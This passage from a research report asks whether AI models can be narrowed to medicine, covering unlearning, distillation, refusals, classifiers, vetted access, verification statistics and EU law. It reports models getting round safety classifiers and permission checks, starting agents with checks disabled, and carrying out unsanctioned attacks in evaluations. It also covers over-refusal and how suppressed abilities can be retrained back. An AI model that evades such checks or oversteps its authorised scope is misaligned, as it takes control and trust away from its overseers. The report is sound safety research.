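| Further trained on mathematics | 50.6% | 53.1% | 15.8% |
| Further trained on code | 29.5% | 6.0% | 21.0% |
| Further trained on academic papers | 33.8% | 6.5% | 0.0% |
| Combined model with all eight experts | 60.4% | 48.5% | 17.2% |

Training on code reduced general knowledge almost to the level of guessing, a much larger loss than the mathematics fine-tuning described earlier caused in programming. A developer could see this as an easy way to make a specialist, but the label on a body of text is an unreliable guide to the abilities it teaches. Mathematics text raised the programming score by nearly 15 points, about three-quarters of the gain from code, while code slightly lowered the mathematics score. Someone who discarded the code model to avoid programming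 ability but kept the mathematics model would still get most of that gain. The effect may come partly from programs inside the mathematics text.

*EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model in which domains form without labels. All the tokens in a document must choose from the same small pool of experts, which leads experts to specialise in kinds of document. When only a quarter of the experts are kept for a given domain, performance there drops by one percentage point, and when an eighth are kept it drops by three, whereas an ordinary mixture of experts breaks down when cut this way. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to keep one domain, but Wang, Bhagia and Min wanted models that need less memory, so they only needed the remaining quarter to work well in its domain. Limiting the model to one domain would also require that quarter to work badly in every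 other domain, and experts that can follow an argument in a medical document can probably follow one in a legal document too.

### Unlearning in a finished model

Unlearning suits a company that already has a strong general model and does not want to pretrain another. The company uses examples of the ability to remove and examples of what to keep, and trains the model further to do badly on the first set and well on the second. This changes the existing weights but not the model's size. Methods differ in what they train the model to do with the unwanted examples.

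- Gradient difference raises the error on the unwanted examples while lowering it on the wanted ones. It minimises (error on wanted text) − (error on unwanted text).
- Maximum entropy trains the model to give every possible next token the same probability on unwanted text, so that its output carries no information.
- Representation misdirection, known as RMU, changes the model's internal activity. On unwanted text it pushes the activity in some layers towards a random direction, and on wanted text it keeps the activity as it was.

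Judged only by a model's answers, unlearning can work well without much harm to other abilities. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) tested two methods for making models with 2.7 to 13 billion weights forget either Harry Potter or a group of politicians. The models kept 93% to 95% of their general performance. Performance on the forgotten subject fell by 5 to 42 percentage points, depending on the method and the model, so a developer cannot assume that a method that works on one model will work on another. On the politicians, the two methods lowered the same 13-billion-weight model's performance by 5 and 27 points.

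*BLADE* (2026) reports a newer method that did far better on a standard test, in which a model with 3 billion weights has to forget facts about invented people. On the smallest version of the task, it scored 0.97 out of 1 on a combined measure of forgetting those facts and keeping other knowledge, while the next best method scored 0.83. Both methods did worse after the researchers trained the models on the forgotten facts again.

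A controlled experiment in *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) shows that editing a model to suppress knowledge may remove little of it. The researchers edited different parts of a model to stop it from outputting a secret it had memorised. A probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, still detected the secret perfectly. Retraining restored the secret within one to three steps, compared with two for an unedited model. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) concludes that unlearning may act more like suppression than removal. Unlearning shifted the model's internal activity in much the same direction whatever the language of the question, and reversing the shift brought back some of the knowledge.

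The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) grades methods on a scale from behavioural suppression to true forgetting, and places most gradient-based methods at the suppression end. In the terms used for Microsoft's proposal, these methods produce a behaviour limit, even when test scores suggest an ability limit.

### Why the ability survives

These methods can fail even when they almost perfectly imitate a model that never learned the subject. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) pretrained a model with 100 million weights on English and Korean, and another of the same design on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to give the same probabilities as the English one, on both Korean and English text, until the two behaved almost identically. When they taught Korean to both, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster.

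Training judges a model only by its answers, so gradient descent that starts from a model with an ability tends to find a nearby set of weights that hides it. An invented example with two weights shows the mechanism. Let *a* be the strength of some useful internal step, such as a learned piece of Korean grammar, and let *b* be how strongly that step affects the answers. The ability is

ability = a × b

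and the model starts with a = 3 and b = 1. Unlearning reduces the product to zero in small steps. Each step changes *b* in proportion to *a*, and *a* in proportion to *b*, so the smaller weight moves faster. With very small steps, a² − b² stays constant at 8, and the process ends with b = 0 and a = √8, or about 2.83. The answers now show no ability at all, but the internal step keeps 94% of its strength. Retraining mainly has to restore *b*. In this example the ability gets back to 90% of its old level about six times as fast as in a fresh network that starts with a = 0.1 and b = 0.

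### Distilling into a fresh network

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. Companies routinely use it to make smaller and cheaper models. Lee and colleagues applied unlearning to a model and then distilled the result into a student with random weights, using unlabelled pretraining text. The student learned to do what the teacher still did, and nothing in its training pushed it to develop what the teacher no longer showed. In the two-weight example, the student starts with a = 0.1 and b = 0, is trained only on answers without the ability, and never builds up *a*.

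Students distilled from an unlearned teacher relearned the removed ability far more slowly than models that had only gone through unlearning, and in some cases about as slowly as a model trained on perfectly filtered data. Lee and colleagues tested the method on Korean and on arithmetic, where the models had to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division. Distillation worked better when unlearning had removed more of the teacher's unwanted ability and preserved more of the wanted one. On arithmetic, unlearning with maximum entropy left the teacher with 80% accuracy on the wanted problems and 1.3% on the unwanted ones. RMU left it with 62% and 6.8%, and distillation helped less.

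Training a student from nothing costs a great deal, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model partially and repairing it by distillation. They set

new weights = (1 − α) × old weights + α × β × random noise

and chose α between 0 and 1. With α = 0 nothing changes, and with α = 1 and β = 1 the student starts from random weights. More damage gave more resistance to relearning but required more computing to repair. In the two-weight example, shrinking the weights by 60% and leaving out the noise makes relearning take about 2.7 times as long as after unlearning alone.

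At its strongest setting, the method matched the robustness of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the compute. That saves little for a company whose original pretraining run was very large. The larger saving is in labels, which the method needed for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. A company that already planned to distil its model could add the unlearning step with little extra compute.

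The results were more mixed in the only test on an existing commercial model. Lee and colleagues used the method to remove weapons-related knowledge from Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 2 billion weights. The model became more resistant to relearning, but its general knowledge score fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods achieved a similar balance between removing weapons-related knowledge and keeping the rest. Lee and colleagues suspect that they trained the student too little, since they used text amounting to only 0.015% of the original pretraining corpus. Their explanation is plausible, but testing it would require much more training.

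### Keeping medicine and forgetting the rest

Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *Exclusive Unlearning*, come closest to what Microsoft would need. They specify only what a model should keep. The method takes a finished general model and a set of medical instructions with answers, and has the model generate a large amount of text of its own as a sample of everything it knows. Training then lowers

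λ × (average log probability of the model's own text) + (1 − λ) × (error on the medical examples)

where λ sets the balance. The first part pushes the model towards giving every token the same probability, and the second keeps its medical answers intact. If the output on a question is close enough to uniform, the system returns a fixed refusal.

They tried this on four models with 1 to 7 billion weights. The largest, OLMo-2-7B, changed as follows.

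| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical multiple-choice questions, average of four exams | 50.6% | 47.5% |
| General knowledge (guessing scores 25%) | 44.2% | 23.1% |
| Elementary science (guessing scores 25%) | 76.3% | 47.9% |
| Physical common sense (guessing scores 50%) | 77.3% | 64.2% |
| School mathematics problems | 71.3% | 0.4% |
| Harmful answers to disguised requests, on one of two test sets | 29.2% | 0.3% |

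The model did almost as well as before on medical exams, and GPT-5 rated its free-form answers to medical questions almost as highly. It became much worse at other subjects, but it still answered many questions about biology and health, which Sasaki and colleagues found were close to medicine in the model's internal activity. Disguised harmful requests almost never worked. These results are better than a sceptic would have predicted, and the researchers got them without a list of harmful subjects.

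The mathematics score is more puzzling, because a doctor needs school arithmetic to work out a dose. Either the model lost the ability to do arithmetic, which would make it a poor medical assistant, or it could still do it but produced nonsense when the question did not look medical. The model's quick recovery favours the second explanation. After further training on 400 general examples, one of the narrowed models gave harmful answers about 40% of the time, and Sasaki and colleagues conclude that the abilities were suppressed rather than erased. They recommend the method only where nobody will fine-tune the model afterwards. A hospital that runs the model on its own servers and adapts it to local records would not meet that condition.

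The obvious remedy is to distil the narrowed model into a fresh network, but the student would face the same data shortage as a model trained on a medicine-only corpus. The teacher's output is close to uniform outside medicine, so the student could learn only from medical text. It might still do better than a model trained on clinical papers, because the teacher could generate as much medical text as the developer wanted and its probabilities carry more information than the words alone. But the teacher would be no better than the original model, and the best of the four scored about 50% on medical exams. When Sasaki and colleagues trained a network with random weights on their medical examples, it scored nearly 0%, though their set of about 52,000 instructions is far too small to settle what medical pretraining could achieve.

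### Where reasoning would go

To keep only medical abilities, a developer would have to reverse the arrangement that makes localisation work. In Roland and colleagues' larger experiments, the core learned from 99% of the text and the removable modules from the other 1%. A medical version would need a core of shared skills, a medical module, and removable modules for everything else. Unlabelled text would have to go into the removable modules by default, because no classifier can cover every subject in advance. The developer would also have to find out how small the core could be. Roland and colleagues report that models with no shared core perform badly when some domains have little text, because every module has to learn basic language for itself.

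Reasoning would also end up in the core, and no choice of labels would confine it to medicine. If diagnosis and programming share a skill such as ruling out explanations, the shared weights are the most efficient place to store it. A developer could make each module learn its own version, but the medical module would then get less practice. Or the developer could assign reasoning to the medical module, but then turning that module on would make the same reasoning available for any other task the model attempts.

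Distillation has the same limitation. In the two-weight example, the student never builds *a* because nothing it learns requires it. If medical answers also depend on *a*, the student has to build it and lacks only the link from *a* to the forbidden subject. Relearning would then be nearly as quick as after ordinary unlearning. The experiments with Korean largely avoided this difficulty, since a model can write good English without any Korean.

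In Lee and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, a model lost multiplication but kept most of its addition, which shows that a developer can sometimes separate closely related skills. Removing only multiplication is probably easier than removing only addition, since addition does not rely on multiplication. Hacking may be like multiplication, a skill that a developer can remove without removing the reasoning it relies on. But Roland and colleagues' core included ordinary code, and their cybersecurity module learned from research papers. If hacking skill comes largely from general improvements, as Anthropic believes it did in Claude Mythos Preview, deleting such a module might leave much of the danger in the core. The developer of a medical model would then have to make all of its programming skill removable, even if that made it worse at diagnosis.

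Roland and colleagues share Anthropic's doubt that any method can cleanly separate abilities that overlap heavily, and Cloud and colleagues claim only that their method could make the trade-off more efficient. Roland and colleagues also do not know whether post-training would strengthen the separation or erode it. Developers of medical AI need to know this early, because months of reinforcement learning on diagnosis would train the shared core as well as the medical module.

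## Restricting a general model in use

Methods for removing abilities are still mostly experiments on small models, so companies that sell specialised products usually leave the general model whole and restrict what customers can get from it. They combine written instructions, trained refusals, classifiers that check requests and answers, limits on tools and data, and checks on who the customer is. Each of these is a use limit or a behaviour limit, and none removes any of the model's knowledge or skill.

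### Instructions

The easiest restriction to add is the system prompt, text that the product's maker places ahead of whatever the user types. A hospital's assistant might start with an instruction to answer questions about diagnosis and decline everything else. The maker can write this in an afternoon and change it in minutes. A system prompt is part of the product, like a use limit, but it works only if the model follows it, so it is no more reliable than a behaviour limit.

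Anthropic has measured what a system prompt adds, although for harmful requests instead of off-topic ones. Without a system prompt, Claude Opus 5 gave harmless answers to 96.34% of harmful requests and refused 0.09% of innocent ones. On Anthropic's consumer site, which adds a system prompt, the figures were 98.54% and 0.47%. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell signals from noise, separates two possible reasons for such a change. The model could have become better at telling the two kinds of request apart, or merely readier to refuse. The measure of telling them apart is

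d′ = z(h) − z(f)

where *h* is the share of harmful requests handled safely, *f* is the share of innocent requests refused, and *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. Without the prompt, d′ is 1.79 + 3.12, or 4.91. With the prompt, it is 2.18 + 2.60, or 4.78. The prompt therefore made the model readier to refuse without making it more discerning. This is a rough calculation, because it counts every harmless answer as a refusal. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* reaches the same conclusion, as its title (2026) indicates.

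If this also holds for topics, a stricter instruction would make a medical assistant refuse more off-topic requests and also more borderline medical ones, such as a question about whether a patient can drive home after a procedure.

Early research found models poor at judging what is in scope. *ELOQ* (2024) tested whether models notice that a document they were given does not answer a question, which is a narrower idea of scope than a field like medicine. Two worked examples in the prompt substantially improved all the models. *OffTopicEval* (2025) came closer to testing a domain limit by giving models specific jobs and checking, in several languages, whether they accepted requests that belonged to the job and refused others. All the models were unreliable, including the strongest, though prompts that steered a model back to its instructions or to the user's question helped substantially.

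Newer models probably follow such instructions better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that its flagship model resisted 99.99% of users' attempts to override a developer's instructions. But OpenAI ran these tests itself, and obeying a clear instruction is easier than judging whether a question counts as medicine.

### Training a model to stay on topic

A developer can also train the model to refuse requests outside its product's purpose, so that a documentation assistant won't write poetry, for example. This is a behaviour limit in the strict sense. *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2024) tested this approach on three families of models and many kinds of task. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning worked best when the examples of irrelevant requests were varied. When the examples were too alike, Circuit Breakers did quite well. This method disrupts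 the model's internal activity on unwanted requests, much as RMU does in unlearning.

Relying on varied examples is difficult in medicine, because the irrelevant requests include everything that is not medical. A developer can collect poems, legal questions and programming tasks, but customers will make requests that these examples don't cover. The training also costs more than writing a prompt, and fine-tuning can disturb other behaviour, as Elcock and colleagues found.

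Trained refusals have improved quickly. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of deliberately tricky cyber prompts, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the system card, Astra also handled 99.8% of severe biology requests safely, up from 94.3% for Sol, but it wrongly refused 2.2% of harmless biology requests, twice Sol's rate.

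These refusals can also make a model look less able than it is. On a 60-question test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63.33%, below the expert baseline of 80%. When OpenAI counted all 16 refusals and cautious partial answers as correct, the score rose to 90%. The higher score is an upper bound, since Astra might have got some of those questions wrong, but the lower one partly reflects its reluctance to answer.

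Tests of whether a model stays within its authorised scope can also give conflicting results. OpenAI set traps in simulated hacking tasks to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. Sol did so in 56% of tests and Astra in none. But AISI reported on 28 September 2026 that, in AISI's own simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it relies on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The two tests differ in many ways, so both results may be right. If they are, a medical model that stays on topic in its developer's tests might still stray in a hospital.

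### Classifiers on requests and answers

A classifier is a separate program that checks the conversation and can block it. OpenAI uses a fast classifier to find conversations about biology, chemistry or hacking, and sends them to a slower model that compares the answer with a list of threats. For higher-risk uses, other classifiers read Astra's internal activity as it writes and pause the output for a further check. Anthropic has a similar system to detect hacking. A simple probe of the model's internal activity screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a second language model.

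Classifiers that block requests are a use limit, because they are software around the model. The company pays for the extra computing, and customers put up with mistakes. Anthropic deliberately gave the classifiers on its newest public model a wide safety margin and says they will block some harmless work. OpenAI warns that its safeguards may interrupt tasks that don't appear related to hacking.

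Combining safeguards helps most when they fail on different requests. Suppose a model's trained refusals let through 8.5% of tricky requests and a classifier alone would miss 5%. If the failures are unrelated, only about 0.4% get past both. If every request the classifier misses also gets past the refusals, 5% still get through. OpenAI therefore trains its biology refusals separately from its classifiers.

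All these classifiers look for a few dangerous subjects in otherwise unrestricted traffic. Limiting a model to medicine requires a classifier that recognises medical requests and blocks everything else, so its mistakes affect more ordinary users. If a hospital sends its assistant 10,000 requests a day, 9,900 of them medical, a classifier that is wrong 1% of the time in both directions would block 99 of the 100 off-topic requests and 99 medical ones. Half of the blocked requests would be legitimate, and staff would soon ask for a looser setting.

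### Tools, data and customers

A developer can also restrict what the model is connected to. The chest-pain assistant, for example, cannot send an email if the developer gives it no email tool. This is a use limit, and its strength depends on how well the software enforces it. The limit also makes the system less useful, since a diagnostic system that cannot search medical literature or order tests can do less for the patient.

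A 2026 AISI test shows why a technical barrier is better than a written instruction. AISI asked AI agents to attack a simulated network and gave them live internet access so that they could work as human attackers do. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks they could attack and some they could not, but did not specify how they were allowed to use the internet. GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions while looking for a way in. AISI had also switched off the cyber classifiers, so the public cannot use the version tested. Restricting the internet connection to approved sites would have made such actions much harder, whatever the model tried.

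Vetted access sets different use limits for different customers. OpenAI runs one programme for security researchers and another for life-science organisations, and both allow narrowly defined work that its safeguards would otherwise block. OpenAI still monitors this work and blocks the most dangerous kinds of help. Applicants face paperwork and delay, which are probably hardest on small laboratories with legitimate needs.

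### One model, two sets of safeguards

Two releases from September 2026 show how much ability can remain behind these layers. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 to the public and Claude Mythos 5.1 to vetted customers, and says they have identical weights. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported in June that an earlier pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, had the same arrangement.

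When Fable 5.1's classifiers flag a request about hacking, most interfaces pass it to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. The classifiers fired consistently on every hacking evaluation Anthropic ran, so Anthropic concluded that Fable 5.1 performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on these tasks. With the safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 turned known Firefox crashes into working attacks in 245 of 250 attempts. Opus 5, which is stronger than Opus 4.8, succeeded in 131.

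The strong model keeps its ability when a request is passed to a much weaker model, but the customer gets something like an ability limit as long as the classifier recognises the request. A medical product could reverse the arrangement by using the strong model only for questions that a classifier recognises as medical and sending everything else to a weak one. If the classifier missed a medical question, the patient would get a worse answer instead of a refusal, and the mistake might be harder to notice.

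OpenAI's Astra gives a similar result. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, while a programme called Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders more freedom. OpenAI measured how often its models completed two kinds of security work under each arrangement.

| Model and task | Default access | Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, writing proof-of-concept attacks | 5% | 90% |
| GPT-6 Astra, writing proof-of-concept attacks | 2.4% | 92% |
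| GPT-5.6 Sol, simulated attacks to test defences | 8% | 66% |
| GPT-6 Astra, simulated attacks to test defences | 7.4% | 76.9% |

Astra completes less of this work than Sol under default access but more under Daybreak Blue. Astra, the newer model, is much better at hacking than Sol, although its public version appears slightly worse. Irregular, a security laboratory that tested Astra for OpenAI, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that it solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, compared with 34 for Sol.

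Neither pair is domain-limited in Microsoft's sense, since both public models still write software, draft contracts and answer medical questions. The companies have restricted only a few dangerous subjects. A model limited to medicine would have to refuse many more kinds of requests, and these releases don't show how well that would work.

### Specialised products on general models

Many specialised products run on the same general models. Claude Security, which scans a company's code for flaws and suggests patches for people to review, runs on Mythos 5.1. Every customer of Anthropic's enterprise service can use it, although only vetted customers can use Mythos 5.1 directly. The product's design limits customers to one use of a model that is very capable at hacking. Microsoft's MAI-DxO similarly restricts general models such as o3 and GPT-5 to medical diagnosis.

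In the life sciences, Anthropic offers vetted organisations Mythos 5.1 with its biology safeguards relaxed. The model scores highest on most of Anthropic's own biology and chemistry tests. On organic chemistry, for example, it scores 69.2%, compared with 65.7% for Opus 5. A laboratory that designs proteins with it uses the same weights that produced the Firefox attacks, though separate safeguards still block such attacks. In health care, Google's Med-PaLM 2 and MedGemma also began as general models.

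A general model can remain useful for medicine when safeguards restrict it in other fields. Fable 5.1 scored 74.2% with its classifiers on in HealthBench Professional, a test built from conversations written by physicians. Opus 5, which took over whenever the classifiers blocked a request, scored 73.4% on its own. Anthropic did not run the test on Mythos 5.1, so the result doesn't show how much the safeguards affected the score.

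### The case for restricting use

Restricting how a model is used costs far less than changing what it can do, because the company needs no new pretraining run. The company can also use the strongest general model available, and Microsoft's own results suggest that most of the diagnostic skill comes from the general model. When a better model appears, the company can replace the old one and keep much of the surrounding software.

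A developer that restricts a model in use can also correct its mistakes. Anthropic found Fable 5's safeguards too strict for people defending their own systems, so it changed the rules for Fable 5.1 to let everyone search source code for flaws. It still blocked the same search in compiled programs, which attackers more often need. A developer that had removed the skill from the weights could not have made such a precise change, or restored the skill for one trusted customer.

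The restrictions may also be enough to prevent ordinary misuse. Trajectory Labs, a testing company under contract to Anthropic, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests on Fable 5.1 without getting a complete working attack from that model alone. In a separate test, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan got useful information on 2 of 200 harmful or dual-use questions. Most people who misuse a hospital assistant will put in far less effort than these testers did. Anthropic describes getting past the safeguards as extremely difficult but not impossible.

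This approach is weaker when the model itself gets around the restrictions. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found rare cases of the model working around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks to finish a task, and very rare cases of it starting other agents with permission checks disabled. These made up fewer than 0.01% of the monitored completions, and Anthropic found no sign that the model was pursuing goals of its own. A rate just under that limit would still mean nearly 100 cases per million completions, and a widely used assistant would quickly pass a million.

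## How a domain limit could be verified

On most of Claude Fable 5.1's interfaces, an older, weaker model answers hacking questions, so tests run there badly understate what Fable's own weights can do. Verifying that a medical system is narrow means ruling out this kind of underestimate for every ability outside medicine that could do serious harm.

A domain limit is hard to verify because showing that a model lacks an ability is much harder than showing that it has one. One working attack on a test network proves that a model can attack networks, no matter how the tester got the model to produce it. If the model fails a hundred times, the tester knows only that it failed those tasks with those instructions and tools.

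### What testers have to settle beforehand

Testers should write down the domain's borders before they see results. Otherwise, the developer of a medical model can decide afterwards that whatever the model does well counts as medicine. Reasonable definitions already differ. Rathi and Radford's definition of medicine left out psychiatry and epidemiology, which a hospital would surely include.

Nobody can test a medical AI on everything outside medicine, so a tester needs a list of the abilities that matter, such as attacking computers, helping to make weapons, manipulating people and doing AI research. A few harmless abilities, such as school mathematics and ordinary programming, are also worth including because they are easy to test. A model that passes a programming course clearly has no ability limit on programming.

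The testers must also decide how well a model has to perform to count as having the ability. Requiring it to fail completely is rarely the right standard, since a model that can explain a treatment to a patient can also write a passable scam letter. On a multiple-choice test, the natural comparison is random guessing. For practical tasks, the testers could compare the model with a person who has a search engine, or with the best model that anyone can download.

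Comparing a medical model's hacking ability with a free model's makes sense for misuse, because a criminal gains nothing from a medical model that hacks worse than a free one. The comparison is too lenient for the risk that the medical model itself might act against its operators, because it is connected to the hospital's network, unlike the free model. The comparison also gets more lenient every year as free models improve.

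Finally, the testers need to decide how much effort they will spend on elicitation. A claim that a model "cannot" do something is incomplete without a description of the time, money, tools and access the testers had.

### What a run of failures can prove

Suppose a model succeeds at some kind of task with a fixed probability *p*, and each run is independent of the others. The chance that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance is exactly 5%:

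(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true success rate were any higher than this, *n* straight failures would happen less than 5% of the time.

| Runs with no success | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The bound is close to 3 divided by the number of runs, so cutting it by a factor of ten takes ten times as many runs.

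A bound of 1% is less reassuring than it sounds, because a misuser can also try many times. If the true rate is exactly at the bound, someone who makes as many attempts as the testers did has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Suppose a regulator wants a stronger result, in which a misuser with *m* attempts has at most a 5% chance of any success. Then *p* can be no higher than 1 − 0.95^(1/m), and the number of failures the testers need is

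n = m × log 0.05 / log 0.95 ≈ 58 × m

To account for a misuser who makes 100 attempts, evaluators need about 5,800 runs without a success. That is feasible for short questions but very expensive for simulated attacks that take hours each.

The runs also have to be independent, and they often aren't. If the 300 runs consist of 30 tasks attempted ten times each, and the model always does the same thing on a given task, the repeats add nothing and the bound is 9.5%, the same as for 30 runs. New tasks are therefore more informative than repeats, though they take more work to write.

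A domain limit covers many abilities, so verifying it takes even more runs. If testers check 20 abilities at the 95% level and the true rates are just above the bounds, they should expect about one of the bounds to be wrong. To be 95% confident in all 20 at once, they can allow each one an error probability of 0.05 / 20, or 0.0025. Because 0.0025 is 0.05 squared, each ability needs twice as many runs as it would if tested alone. Getting all 20 bounds down to 1% would take about 600 runs each, or 12,000 in total.

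All of this applies only to tasks like those tested, with the same weights, prompts and tools. A model that fails at writing malicious software for office computers might manage it for an insulin pump. A hospital might later fine-tune the model on its own records, or connect it to a search tool that supplies what it never learned, much as O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models the missing text. A new prompting method might bring out a skill the testers missed. Repeating the same test does not reduce these uncertainties, which are probably larger than the statistical one.

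### How much elicitation changes the score

A weak attempt to draw out a model's abilities can badly understate them. GPT-5.5, for example, gained about 15 points from Microsoft's orchestrator. Prompting methods have had large effects for years. GPT-4 answered about 82% of the MedQA exam questions correctly when Microsoft researchers asked them directly, and the Medprompt method removed nearly half of its errors. Taking a vote over several attempts added seven points to QwQ-32B's score on PubMedQA. For dangerous skills, the gap can be much larger when the developer has restricted the model. GPT-5.6 Sol completed proof-of-concept attacks 18 times as often for vetted defenders as under its default safeguards.

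In 2023 Tom Davidson and colleagues surveyed ways to improve a model after training, including better prompts, tools, supporting software and small amounts of fine-tuning. They expressed each gain as the increase in training computation that would have produced the same improvement. Most were worth more than a fivefold increase, and some more than a twentyfold one. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used in frontier training runs grows about fivefold a year, so a tester who skips these methods could underestimate a model by the equivalent of one to two years of that growth. These figures are rough because the survey compared results from different papers and ran no experiments of its own.

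Testers of a domain limit need to check their own skill. One good way is to apply the same procedure to the general base model that the limited model was made from. If they get working malicious software from the base model but none from a version limited to medicine, that is some evidence that the limit works. If they get none from either, they may be bad at eliciting it. A model trained only on medical data has no base model, so testers could use a general model of similar size instead.

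This check is still not conclusive, because a developer's narrowing may hide a skill so that the old procedure no longer works. A model might also perform worse in a test than elsewhere, for reasons the testers cannot see.

### Retraining as a test

Further training is the most demanding form of elicitation. The testers fine-tune the model on the forbidden subject, measure its score as they go, and record how much training it needs to reach the chosen threshold. A skill that was only suppressed returns quickly, while one the model never had takes longer because the testers have to teach it.

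The amount of retraining a model needs to recover a removed ability should be compared with the amount needed to learn it from scratch. In the biology experiment with removable weights, the model that had gone through ordinary unlearning recovered after training on about a tenth as much biology as it had in pretraining, while the one whose biology weights the researchers had deleted needed about two-thirds as much. The ideal comparison is a model of the same size and general ability that has never been trained on the subject. A ratio near 1 means that the limited model needs about as much training as that model to learn the subject.

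A fast recovery can still be ambiguous, because the model may have learned the material afresh from the fine-tuning text. In 2024 Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger published a test that avoids this problem. They fine-tuned models on some of the facts that unlearning was supposed to have removed, then tested them on other removed facts that nobody could have guessed from the first set. The models regained 88% of their original accuracy on the facts they had not been retrained on, so those facts must still have been in the weights.

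The same split would work for skills. For example, testers could train a medical model on attacks against web servers, then test it on attacks against mobile phones. The results would be harder to interpret than for facts, because learning one kind of attack would itself teach some of the other. Testers would use the comparison model to estimate how much transfer to expect.

Testers should also vary the training method, since recovery can depend on the optimiser and the learning rate, and report which method restored the capability with the least compute. A short test can make a limit look much stronger than it is, because training on half a million tokens may restore none of the capability when ten million would restore all of it.

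The level at which the score stops rising matters as much as how fast it rises. A thief might steal a medical model with no hacking ability and spend $50,000 to restore some. If the model ends up no better at hacking than a free general model, the thief has wasted the money. But if it kept superhuman reasoning from its medical training and lacked only facts about software, it might become much better at hacking than any free model. A regulator who looked only at the price of restoring the ability would treat both cases alike.

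These tests require the weights, or at least permission to fine-tune the model, and the control test also requires the base model. A hospital that buys access through a cloud service normally has none of these. The developer, a government institute or an auditor with unusual access would therefore need to verify an ability limit, and customers would have to rely on the verifier's report.

### Narrowness in European law

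Lawmakers have had to define generality without any of these tests. The EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission intends to apply this definition.

Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model is presumed to be general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, or make images or video from text. That much computation is typical of a model with a billion weights trained on a large dataset. The Commission chose these outputs because models that produce language can usually do more kinds of task. It accepts that training compute is an imperfect proxy, according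 to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

The presumption can fail in both directions, since a large model whose tasks are too narrow does not count as general-purpose, and a smaller one with unusual breadth may. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* explains that the Commission's examples of narrow models include ones that only transcribe speech or fill in missing parts of an image. A model that sings lyrics supplied by the user is also narrow. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) adds specialised models for weather and games. All of these were built to be narrow, rather than starting as general models that someone later restricted.

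A medical system built on a general base would almost certainly not count as narrow. The base meets both criteria, and a medical label on the product doesn't change what the base can do. If the same company does the medical training, the Commission treats the result as a later stage of the same model. Keeping the base in-house doesn't avoid the rules either, because, as Bird & Bird points out, a developer that sells a system built on its own unreleased general model is deemed to have put the model on the market too.

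A hospital group that fine-tunes someone else's general model becomes the provider of a general-purpose model only if the change is significant, which the European Commission presumes when the new training uses more than a third of the original compute. Even then, its duties cover only the modification, and the original developer remains responsible for the rest.

This rule makes sense for paperwork but would be a poor guide to whether a limit has survived, because someone could undo a domain limit completely without changing the model enough for the law to presume the change is significant. In the biology experiment, 92 million tokens restored the deleted ability in a model pretrained on 3.7 billion tokens. That is about 2.5% of the original training, far below a third.

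A developer could still try to rebut the presumption for a model that has lost most of its abilities outside one domain, such as the one Sasaki and colleagues narrowed to medicine. But medicine contains many tasks, and a model that takes a history, proposes tests, summarises a record and explains a treatment in plain words arguably already performs a wide range of them. The Commission says it will assess cases individually, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

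The Act has a second threshold for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes when training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider may argue that its model lacks high-impact capabilities, defined as ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the European Commission accepts or rejects the argument. This is the closest thing in EU law to a formal claim that a large model cannot do something. The argument would be awkward for the maker of a superhuman diagnostic model, which would be designed to exceed the most advanced models in one field.

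The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. They include documentation and, for systemic-risk models, also evaluation, incident reporting and security. None of them forbids a general model, so a medical developer has little reason to dispute that its model is general-purpose unless it wants to avoid the extra work.

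### Specialised systems in the MIRI draft treaty

Whether a domain limit can be verified would matter much more under the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025). The treaty is meant to stop the development of superintelligence until alignment is solved, perhaps for decades. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require reporting and approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. It would also ban post-training above 10^23 FLOP, mainly to prevent large modifications of existing models.

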